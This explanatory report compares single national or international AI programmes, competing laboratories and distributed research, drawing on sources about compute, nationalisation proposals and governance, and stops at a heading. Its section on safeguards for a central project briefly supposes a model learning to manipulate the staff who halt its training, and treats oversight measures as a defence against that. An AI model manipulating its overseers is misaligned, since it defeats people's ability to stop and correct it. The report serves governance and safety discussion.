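# How the organisation of frontier AI development affects its speed, its safety and its spread across the economy

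## Three ways to organise the building of general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can do many kinds of task and that businesses can adapt to many industries, such as a chatbot that drafts contracts, writes software and summarises medical research. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable current systems, which are known as the frontier. A government could instead gather the money and researchers into one programme, as the United States did for the atomic bomb, or thousands of groups could publish their findings and build on one another's work. Economists, AI researchers and officials disagree about which arrangement brings the fastest progress, does the least harm and spreads the technology furthest through the economy.

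### From data to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, divides the building of a model into stages, though in practice they overlap. Developers first collect text, images and code, largely from the internet, and remove duplicates and harmful material. They then use this data to pre-train a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. The network processes an immense number of examples, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The final numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.

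Post-training turns this raw model into a useful one. People write or grade sample answers, and the developer trains the model further on them. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answers and supply the reward. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them, then add web search, safety filters and an interface, and release the system. Most leading developers keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. Some publish open-weight models, whose weights the public can download.

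All of this requires compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to power them. Pre-training has traditionally been the largest single use of compute, but the final training run behind a released model accounts for a small part of research compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that share for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. It divides the number of arithmetic operations behind each released model by the speed that chips reach in practice, multiplies the resulting chip-hours by a rental price, and compares that cost with the company's total spending on research compute. Final runs made up 12.3% of the total at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI gave 9.6% of about $5 billion in 2024. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies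 never released. The error bars are wide, and the figures are shares of spending, not of operations. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations, because chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments.

Answering users' requests is the other large cost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and half to serve its products.

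These proportions matter for organisation because most of the research money is spent on learning what works, and that knowledge leaks. A company that hears which ideas succeeded can skip part of the search. It can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude. If followers do search less, final runs should take a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax's figure fits that but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. It does seem clear that a small group can afford post-training when somebody else has paid for the base model, but can almost never afford pre-training at the frontier.

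### Four questions that tell the structures apart

A single programme is one organisation that pools money, staff and compute to pursue one stated goal, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Competing laboratories are several large organisations that each build their own frontier models and keep most results private. In distributed research, many independent groups share their results and nobody controls the whole.

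| | Single programme | Competing laboratories | Distributed research |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many independent efforts? | One | Several, each able to build a frontier model alone | Many, most of them small |
| Who sets the goal? | The programme's leaders, usually for a government or a group of governments | Each company's managers and investors | Each group for itself |
| Who sees the results? | Members, and outsiders as far as the leaders permit | Mostly the laboratory that got them | Anyone |
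| Who pays? | Mainly taxpayers | Investors and customers | Universities, research grants, donors, and firms that give work away |

The Manhattan Project is the standard historical example of a single programme. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the nearest current one, a US initiative to build one national AI platform for science. Texas Instruments and Fairchild were competing laboratories when they separately developed the integrated circuit at the end of the 1950s, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are now. The historical example of distributed research is university work on neural networks around 2010, when groups in several countries published their methods for anyone to reuse. The current example is the community on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data.

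Developers of open-weight models share the weights but may still withhold the training data and code. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey, covers 95 notable models from 2025. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of them and released it as open source for four. A company that releases weights but withholds its data and code has more in common with a competing laboratory than the word "open" suggests, because other groups can use and modify the model but can't easily repeat or check the work that produced it.

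### Who builds frontier AI in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the field. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on a common set of tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon third (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) come next among American developers. Both made up ground during the year, but an investor interviewed for Axios's *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) would not say that they had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic, and a Meta employee said the company still felt behind. The best open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Alibaba is another large Chinese developer, and Mistral, in France, is the main European one.

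Universities have almost stopped building notable AI models on their own. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, of which companies alone produced 87 and universities alone produced one. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The list depends on its compilers' judgement and leaves out a lot of smaller work, so it shows who builds large models but gives little evidence of where ideas come from.

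Compute explains much of which developers lead. Epoch AI measures each developer's computing capacity in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips. At the end of 2025 its middle estimates were 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap heavily. This order doesn't match the ranking of models eleven months later, so other factors clearly matter too, although Anthropic has also been buying compute fast. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

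The number of competing laboratories could fall to two without any government choosing that outcome. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their compute grew fast enough to raise that share by a third each year, it would double in two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. This is an illustration, and the money or the chips may run short first.

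### Where the categories blur

The Genesis Mission has one department in charge and one official aim, but many separate groups do the work. Its first-year cohort comprises 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Taxpayers cover only part of the cost. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reported $159 million in new project awards from the department. On the same day, Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, described a much larger contribution in kind from companies that include Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has rejected reports that his office diverts other research funds to it, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes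 Stock One Year In*.

The competing companies are also less separate than the label implies. Google's researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, and Google's rivals built on it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, itself a competitor. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Musk's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Independence in the table above therefore has to mean independent decisions about what to build, even when companies rent hardware from their rivals.

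Governments both fund these companies and buy from them. Quartz, citing Stanford's survey, reported that Chinese state guidance funds have put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms since 2000. Western governments are tied to AI companies more through contracts, and a large customer can influence what a laboratory works on without owning any of it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models but were seeking defence partnerships by 2026.

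### Speed, safety and spread

Speed here means the time it takes to reach a given capability. It can be measured by recording when the first system reaches a chosen level on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, GPT-6 Astra scores 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 162 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The ranking depends on the subject, as Lee's title indicates, and can also depend on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its own index in October to give most of the weight to tests with private questions or answers, closed models' lead over open-weight ones grew from 3 points to 12. At the same time, the firm launched a separate index that tracks capability over the years on one continuous scale, which is closer to what is needed to measure speed.

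A high score and useful work are also different milestones, and a structure might reach the first early and the second late. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None of the six, which included the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard that the organisation expects of an employee.

Safety has two parts: what developers do to prevent harm and how much harm occurs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares what nine companies do, with the help of an outside panel. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the panel looks at risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The panel has to rely on public material and what the companies provide, so it can be hard to tell secrecy from poor practice.

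The AI Incident Database documented 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, AI News reported. An automated monitor at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recorded a peak of 435 in January 2026 alone. The figures differ largely because the two sources count incidents differently. Both totals would also rise if more people used AI, even if the level of risk stayed the same, so a fair comparison needs incidents per user or per task, weighted by severity. No count can include a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, which is the harm that most worries many advocates of central control.

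Spread covers how many sectors use the technology and who keeps the gains. Economists call a technology general-purpose when many industries use it and improve it, as they did with electricity and with the transistor from Bell Labs. An industry that builds products on such a technology is an application sector. Researchers can use surveys to count the sectors that have adopted AI and to ask how deeply it has changed their work. Gains are harder to trace. Developers' revenue is visible, and Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. But if a hospital downloads a free model and saves a thousand hours of paperwork, the saving doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. That saving is a spillover, a benefit of research that goes to people who did not pay for it. Revenue figures will therefore tend to understate what open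 developers contribute, perhaps by a lot.

### Why the comparison is hard

Nobody can rerun the past decade with a single programme in place of OpenAI and Google. Comparing periods doesn't help much either, because resources grew enormously in the same years that companies took over from universities. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If models improved quickly over that time, the cause may be rivalry or the growth in compute.

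Comparing developers that exist side by side has the same problem. Open-weight and Chinese companies tend to have less money. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If open developers lag, the cause could be openness or simply their smaller budgets. They have also learned from the closed laboratories through published papers and distillation, so their results don't show how far distributed research would get alone.

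Progress in AI has also driven competition, at least as much as the reverse. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in 2022 set off the investment boom that paid for its rivals' data centres. Competition then pushed up researchers' pay, with Meta offering enormous packages to recruit leading researchers. It may also have affected technical choices. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks market pressure was part of the reason, because a larger training run would have delayed the release. The cost of competing is now changing how the companies are funded. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) described OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all heading for the stock market because private money was no longer enough. Because structure, money, talent and rivalry have all changed together, their separate effects are hard to identify, so much of the argument rests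 on economic models, experiments and older technologies that governments and firms organised in different ways.

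## The case for a single programme

People who want one programme to build AGI tend to worry that competing organisations, each afraid that another will get there first, may build a dangerous technology before anyone knows how to control it. They think one or more governments could pool the chips and researchers, end the contest between domestic companies and spend the time gained on safety. They also expect a state to guard the models better than a company can, and to answer to voters for how it uses them.

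### What a programme could do that rival companies can't

The most obvious reason to pool resources in a single programme is cost. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the cost of a frontier training run at $10–100 million and expected it to reach $10–100 billion within a decade if the trend held. The computing cluster for a run costs roughly ten times as much as the run itself. European governments founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, for a similar reason, after particle accelerators had become too expensive for universities and then for small countries.

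Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American developers together had about 3.6 times as much computing capacity as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. A merged programme couldn't put all of that into research unless it stopped serving customers, but it could avoid repeating the same failed experiments at five companies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that companies now repeat one another's ever larger training runs to impress investors, whereas a public programme could set the size of its runs by their cost and benefit to the public.

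One argument for a single programme is that rivalry can weaken companies' safety rules. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that Anthropic's policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single programme could set the same limits for the whole country, with no domestic competitor to gain by ignoring them.

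A single programme could also pause for longer. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, thinks that a pause of even a few months could be hugely valuable during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Developers could then put vast numbers of those systems to work on safety, so MacAskill would rather have extra months after that point than before it. But a developer can pause without losing first place only for as long as its lead over its nearest rival lasts, which may be a few weeks if that rival is another American company. Schneier and Sanders put Chinese and open-source developers a few months behind the leading laboratories, so a merger of the American companies might stretch the available pause from weeks to months, but not to years.

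Theft of the weights could wipe out even those months. RAND, a research institute that often works for the US government, ranks protection of weights on five levels. Level three would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and levels four and five are for attacks by states. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached level three. At the highest levels, staff might need to be citizens, submit to checks on their finances and private lives, ask permission before travelling to conferences, and work without their phones in small rooms with no windows. Belfield expects this to slow research and drive some people away, so he doubts that any company would do it unless the government required the same of its competitors.

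That last point weakens the argument somewhat, because a government could impose the rules on several laboratories and help each of them comply without merging any. Guarding the weights also wouldn't stop every kind of copying. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in June 2024 that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Successful espionage is hard to see from outside, so it's difficult to say whether he was right. The best-documented copying so far is distillation, which needs only a customer's access to the model. A programme could prevent it by keeping its best models from the public, but then everyone who would have used them would lose the benefit.

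The last argument for a single programme is accountability. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first AGI gave its owners power over everybody else. Company boards were not designed to govern political power and have not been tested at it, whereas democratic governments have some record of governing it and a much better claim to legitimacy. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies, who can decide almost alone to release a model, with an American president, who has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. The comparison also counts against a programme that answers to the president. The danger of concentrated power is the main argument against a single programme, so its supporters have to show that public control would spread decisions among more people.

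Security also conflicts with accountability. A programme that keeps secrets from China will keep many of them from its own country's citizens, as the Manhattan Project kept secrets from Congress.

### National programmes and the calls for nationalisation

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended funding a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. MeriTalk reported that this was the first of its 32 recommendations. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, described a broad wish in both parties to outcompete China at a time when neither Congress nor the administration meant to regulate AI much. A state-funded race suits that mood better than safety rules would. The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's publication on AI and geopolitics, called the Commission's evidence for a race "threadbare". Such evidence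 matters because a government that wrongly believes it is barely ahead will take unnecessary risks, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Western observers have often overestimated Chinese AI.

Aschenbrenner both proposes a single programme and predicts one. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expects "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, because he thinks no start-up can handle superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He presents this as a reluctant conclusion. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, quotes him as a "big believer in the American private sector" who nonetheless trusts constitutional checks and balances that have lasted more than 200 years.

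The calls for nationalisation in 2026 had more to do with wealth. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% public stake in the major AI companies. President Trump said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's critical commentary *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, opposed the proposal and warned against nationalisation (Ma, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, 2026). Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, predicted full nationalisation within two years (The Next Web, *Palantir’s Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has mused that AGI might be better as a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize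 AI*.

A public stake alone doesn't create a single programme, though. If the government owned half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic, the two could keep racing each other as before, and the Treasury would profit from whichever won. To get the safety benefits, the government would have to direct the companies' work or merge them.

If investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders would have the government take over both companies and divide each in two. Publicly managed laboratories would develop the models, and regulated utilities, locally or regionally owned like many water companies, would run the data centres. Schneier and Sanders want useful and trustworthy AI and call the pursuit of AGI fanciful, so they share little with the Commission beyond the wish for public control. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues from the danger of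 AI, which he calls a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs shouldn't control.

Price is a serious obstacle to these proposals. Belfield thought nationalisation very unlikely, because buying the companies at market value would cost trillions and seizing them would set off long legal and political fights. Schneier and Sanders would avoid the high price by waiting for a crash, but a crash would probably also mean that AI had disappointed people, which would give a government less reason to want the laboratories. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), objects to all such proposals. He says every big technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety, security, jobs or fairness, and that the United States should refuse them this time too.

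### A partnership with allies

Belfield proposes a public-private partnership led by the United States, with allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and the main AI and chip companies. He ranks it against a private project and a purely national one on seven properties, where 1 is best.

| Property | Private project | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
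| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Free of harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owners to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are Belfield's judgement, and he says specialists don't agree on them. They show a trade-off in including allies. Allies bring money and essential parts of the supply chain, such as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes chips, and the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines that TSMC's factories need. They also make a surprise attack harder to plan, because a president would have to persuade several governments and companies in secret. In exchange, the United States would have to accept more people with access to secrets, more consultation and a real chance that the programme never gets built.

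His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies paid at different tiers and got access in proportion to what they paid, while Lockheed Martin led the contractors. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. The AI partnership would start with a pilot, in which members would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one cluster in the United States and train one model. They would decide on each larger round after seeing the results of the previous one. If all went well, chip makers would eventually sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively. Private developers could then join or make do with smaller models. Agreements with adversaries, who might receive redacted test results as reassurance, would come last.

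Until that chip policy took effect, the partnership would be one more frontier developer among several, so the benefits of ending the domestic race would arrive years after funding began.

### An international project with a monopoly

MacAskill would establish the monopoly at the start. Under Forethought's plan, member states would ban frontier training runs outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. He borrows the structure from Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global satellite network. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later.

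The United States would hold 52% of the equity, enough to carry any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, so if all equity carried votes, the nine together would have 67%, just enough to meet the voting threshold. Any four founders could block a major decision, and so could the United States by itself. But the United States couldn't use the project as a national weapon without the support of other founders.

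Physical safeguards would back up the votes. Half the computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and each founder's leaders could shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a set number of them can recover it but any fewer reveal nothing. Non-member countries that didn't train large models or attack members would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise to respect their sovereignty. Those that did either would lose all AI-related trade.

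MacAskill argues that the United States would have to give up little, and that if it refused, allies could withhold chip-making equipment or build a rival. He thinks these threats become credible only when leaders expect AGI soon, which he considers less likely than not. He has since grown more hesitant about the idea, and now gives more weight to the possibilities that AI-driven research speeds up progress only modestly and that companies make their models safe for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would greatly reduce the need for a monopoly to buy time.

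### CERN for AI, and whether it should be one place

Most Europeans who use the phrase "CERN for AI" want a public institution that would free Europe from dependence on American technology. Belfield thinks the analogy fails for any project that includes adversaries, because CERN, unlike frontier AI, has little military value and no rival to beat.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes an institution that would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years and build general-purpose AI that people can trust. One part would work like ARPA, the American defence research agency, and give programme directors wide freedom to work with universities and companies. In-house teams would do the work that needs secrecy or close daily contact. Member countries would keep final control, advised by two expert boards, one on the mission and one on scaling and deployment.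 The first members would be European Union states, neighbouring states and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

At the rate it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone would use up the institution's three-year budget in about a year. Petropoulos and colleagues, writing before Anthropic's spending had grown that large, argued from the success of China's DeepSeek that the richest developer doesn't always win. They may be right, but an underfunded European laboratory would still be one more competitor. It might improve Europe's bargaining position and produce good safety research, but it wouldn't end a race or create a lead big enough to let a developer slow down.

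European scientists have also disagreed over whether such an institution needs a centre. Hoos and Irgens, who chair a confederation of European AI laboratories, say that it does. They credit CERN's success to a treaty, independence from industry and from any one government, scientific and political delegates from each member, stable long-term funding, visiting researchers who take what they learn back home, and a single site that brings together enough talent, money and equipment for hard technical problems.

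The European Commission's chief scientific advisers instead proposed a distributed institute called EDIRAS, which would supply computing power, cloud services and training to researchers across Europe. In *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science*, Grobert, Kruusmaa and Melloni (2024) defend the proposal by arguing that AI is useful in every discipline, so every university needs fair access. They also fear that a hub would draw the best people away from universities and companies. They cite Britain's Alan Turing Institute as a warning, since a review panel called its centralised governance "a hindrance" because it didn't represent the wider research community.

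That case is weaker than it looks, because the panel's complaint, as quoted, was about who sat on the board, and a hub can have a representative board. CERN's practice of rotating visitors also addresses part of the worry about talent. The two camps are planning for different jobs. A network can give a chemist the access and training needed to use AI, but a team training a frontier model needs a great many chips in one place and people who talk to each other every day. Europe could reasonably have both a network and a hub if it had the money.

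### Seven safeguards for a central project

A country with one programme has no second laboratory to notice its mistakes, so the programme needs its own ways of catching them. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development. After interviewing specialists in AI safety and governance, she recommends seven features for a centralised project.

*Information escalation* is meant to ensure that leaders learn of dangers in time. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after every set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. Urgent warnings would go through a system like CRITIC, which the United States uses for intelligence alerts. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. An employee who objected to a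 decision could stay anonymous by having someone else argue the case.

*Pause protocols* are for training runs that become dangerous before a committee can meet. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run, but a longer stop would need approval from higher up. The person who carries out the halt would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. There would also be planned stops before and after pre-training, before staff use the model for their own work, and before it gets access to more systems. At each stop, the team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it is safe to continue.

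*Board oversight* would prevent the people under pressure to deliver from approving their own work. Civilian experts would judge the safety cases, and Congress would make their decisions binding, whereas the Manhattan Project's panel of physicists could only advise. *Audit and risk monitoring* would add two more teams. The auditors would look for weaknesses in the safety methods and check that people follow the rules. The monitors' only job would be to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage, so that the estimate isn't made by anyone who wants the project to continue.

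Two features concern other countries. A *geopolitics division* would track foreign progress and plan for crises such as a threat of war, stolen weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power. It would also guard against panic over an imaginary race, so Hastings-Woodhouse would keep it separate from the teams building the AI, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify their own speed. A *verification project* would develop ways to check that states keep an agreement to limit AI, perhaps through chips that block forbidden computations. Without it, two governments that both wanted to slow down might continue at full speed because neither could check that the other had slowed.

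The *automated research plan* is meant to stop AI-run research from outpacing human supervision. If AI systems made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review the work, so the project would cap the speed-up.

Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a project that obeyed its rules would have to pause, because nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models far more capable than today's. A government that had founded the project to beat China would be most tempted to overrule the board then. The safeguards conflict with the Commission's instruction to race, so a programme would have to choose between them in advance.

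### Rivals, analogies and targets

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the premises used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons against one. If superintelligence would give its first owner a military advantage large enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence, and governments know this, then China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might sabotage it, or strike data centres and chip factories before it was finished, hoping to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid that danger only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it could hide an enormous construction programme, or if its rivals thought they could still win. In the last case the race would be close, and an American victory far from certain.

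Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side likes mutual restraint best and races only if it expects the other to, so reliable verification could be enough to keep both from racing. They think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. This is doubtful while the companies closest to AGI train and sell their models on the same chips. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that AI is harder to inspect than uranium enrichment, which inspectors can measure, because a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace in a data centre.

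If superintelligence would decide wars, China would have reason to fear it whether a government project or a company such as OpenAI controlled it. A national programme adds to that fear mainly by announcing a military purpose. An allied or international programme could reduce the fear by sharing control and benefits, provided outsiders believed its promises to do so.

The nuclear analogy has other faults. Gibbons cites the observation that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a model that anybody can use and improve. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, say that the Manhattan Project had one intended use, whereas AGI will be valuable in countless fields, so a country gains most by applying it widely. They also fear that secrecy would destroy public trust, and that a contest in building power stations and data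 centres would favour China. They object far more to secrecy and military control than to public spending, and want a large national effort modelled on the Apollo programme, open and led by civilians. Apollo cost about the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project, 0.4% a year, which would be around $100 billion today.

A single programme would also concentrate development in one target. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* predicts that outsiders would consider theft or even military strikes if they thought the first AGI project would end up ruling them. Spreading the computers across several sites would help protect them from bombs, but it would slow training. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites.

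It is less obvious that a single programme would better protect model weights from theft. Suppose, for illustration, that five laboratories each had a one-in-ten chance of having their weights stolen in a given year. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be about 41%. A single programme could face much heavier attack than any of the five and still be safer, as long as its own risk stayed below that figure. A successful thief would, however, always get the best model there was. Even so, the objection that a single programme would attract more attacks succeeds only if those extra attacks outweigh both its better defences and the reduced number of targets.

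### What governments have set up

By late 2026 no government had merged its frontier laboratories or started an AGI programme with a monopoly. The Genesis Mission leaves the American companies independent. The United States has begun to take shares in technology companies. In August 2025 the government turned $8.9 billion in promised grants to the chip maker Intel into a 10% stake, according to Better Than Random's *Wind of change*. The stake came without board seats or votes, so it gives the government no say over what Intel builds.

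Schneier and Sanders point to public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, and to national supercomputing centres in those countries, Germany and Australia that let the public run models. The European Commission has announced a series of large supercomputers called "AI gigafactories" and a set of research grants called AI for Science, and has likened them to a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens reject the comparison because neither has a treaty, a single site or independence from the Commission.

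## The case for several competing laboratories

People who want to keep the frontier laboratories separate expect rivals to try more methods than one organisation would, catch each other's mistakes and sell good models at reasonable prices. Above all, they don't want a single body, public or private, to control the most powerful systems. Many of them accept that rivalry makes developers hurry, but they think governments can limit this with rules, and that it would be much harder to take power back from a programme that had no rivals.

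### What rivalry does for research and for customers

One reason to have several laboratories choose their research separately is that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute describes markets as a discovery process, in which firms try competing ideas and business models and constant turnover shows which work. Under nationalisation, he argues, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop. He makes the same objection to "soft" nationalisation, such as public equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. He would rather deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and general regulations.

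Critics of pooled research sometimes point to nuclear fusion. For decades most of the public money went to one design, the tokamak, which confines hot gas with magnets in a doughnut-shaped chamber. Few people had the money to find out whether another design would have worked sooner. But fusion may have needed better magnets and electronics whatever the design, in which case focusing on one did little harm.

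Thierer's argument works best for ordinary products. When a bad chatbot loses its customers, developers learn from the failure and little harm is done. If a model helped somebody make a pandemic virus, developers would learn from it far too late, and most of the victims would never have been customers.

The most obvious benefit of competition for customers is lower prices. When several models are about equally good, a company that charges much more than its running costs loses business. Competition can also reward reliability, but only if buyers want it and can recognise it. A business will notice if a model deletes its files, but it probably won't notice that the same model would help a stranger build a biological weapon, and it may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says competitors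 sometimes use his company's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it.

Rivals also have the skill and the motive to find each other's faults. In October 2026 Anthropic said publicly that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched its own Mythos models at exploiting weaknesses in software. Such a warning is useful, although a competitor has reasons to exaggerate. Rivals could also test each other by agreement. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Their failure to agree suggests that companies won't reliably do this unless somebody requires it.

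### Racing within the West and with China

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare the two arrangements in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They define centralisation as merging all the Western projects or closing all but the leader, and they use "Western" mostly to mean American.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but probably not by much. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and a government could slow separate companies down by regulating them. A company can also benefit from some kinds of safe behaviour, such as scrutinising a competitor's system or publishing safety research that makes it look more responsible. So the alternative to a single project might be several well-regulated companies, and the difference in racing between the two could be small.

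That regulation is still limited. California has a safety law, SB 53. In September 2026 six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on AI safety, but its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). A company under pressure from a rival can drop a voluntary commitment, so the accord gives little reason to hope that governments will restrain the race.

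In competition with China, the length of the American lead matters most, because it limits how long the United States could pause. Merging the companies' compute might lengthen the lead, so faster progress now could allow slower progress later. But China might merge its laboratories too, perhaps more efficiently. If, for example, the American merger brought American AGI forward by six months and the Chinese response brought Chinese AGI forward by eight, the lead would shrink by two months and everybody would have less time to prepare.

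Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the American project, and China might try to slow it further, for example by blockading Taiwan. Pausing a project founded to beat China would also be politically hard, however long its lead. Hadshar and Davidson can't tell which of these effects would be larger. They are also unsure whether a single project would make theft of the weights more or less likely, because it would be harder to steal from but would attract more determined thieves.

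### How one project concentrates power

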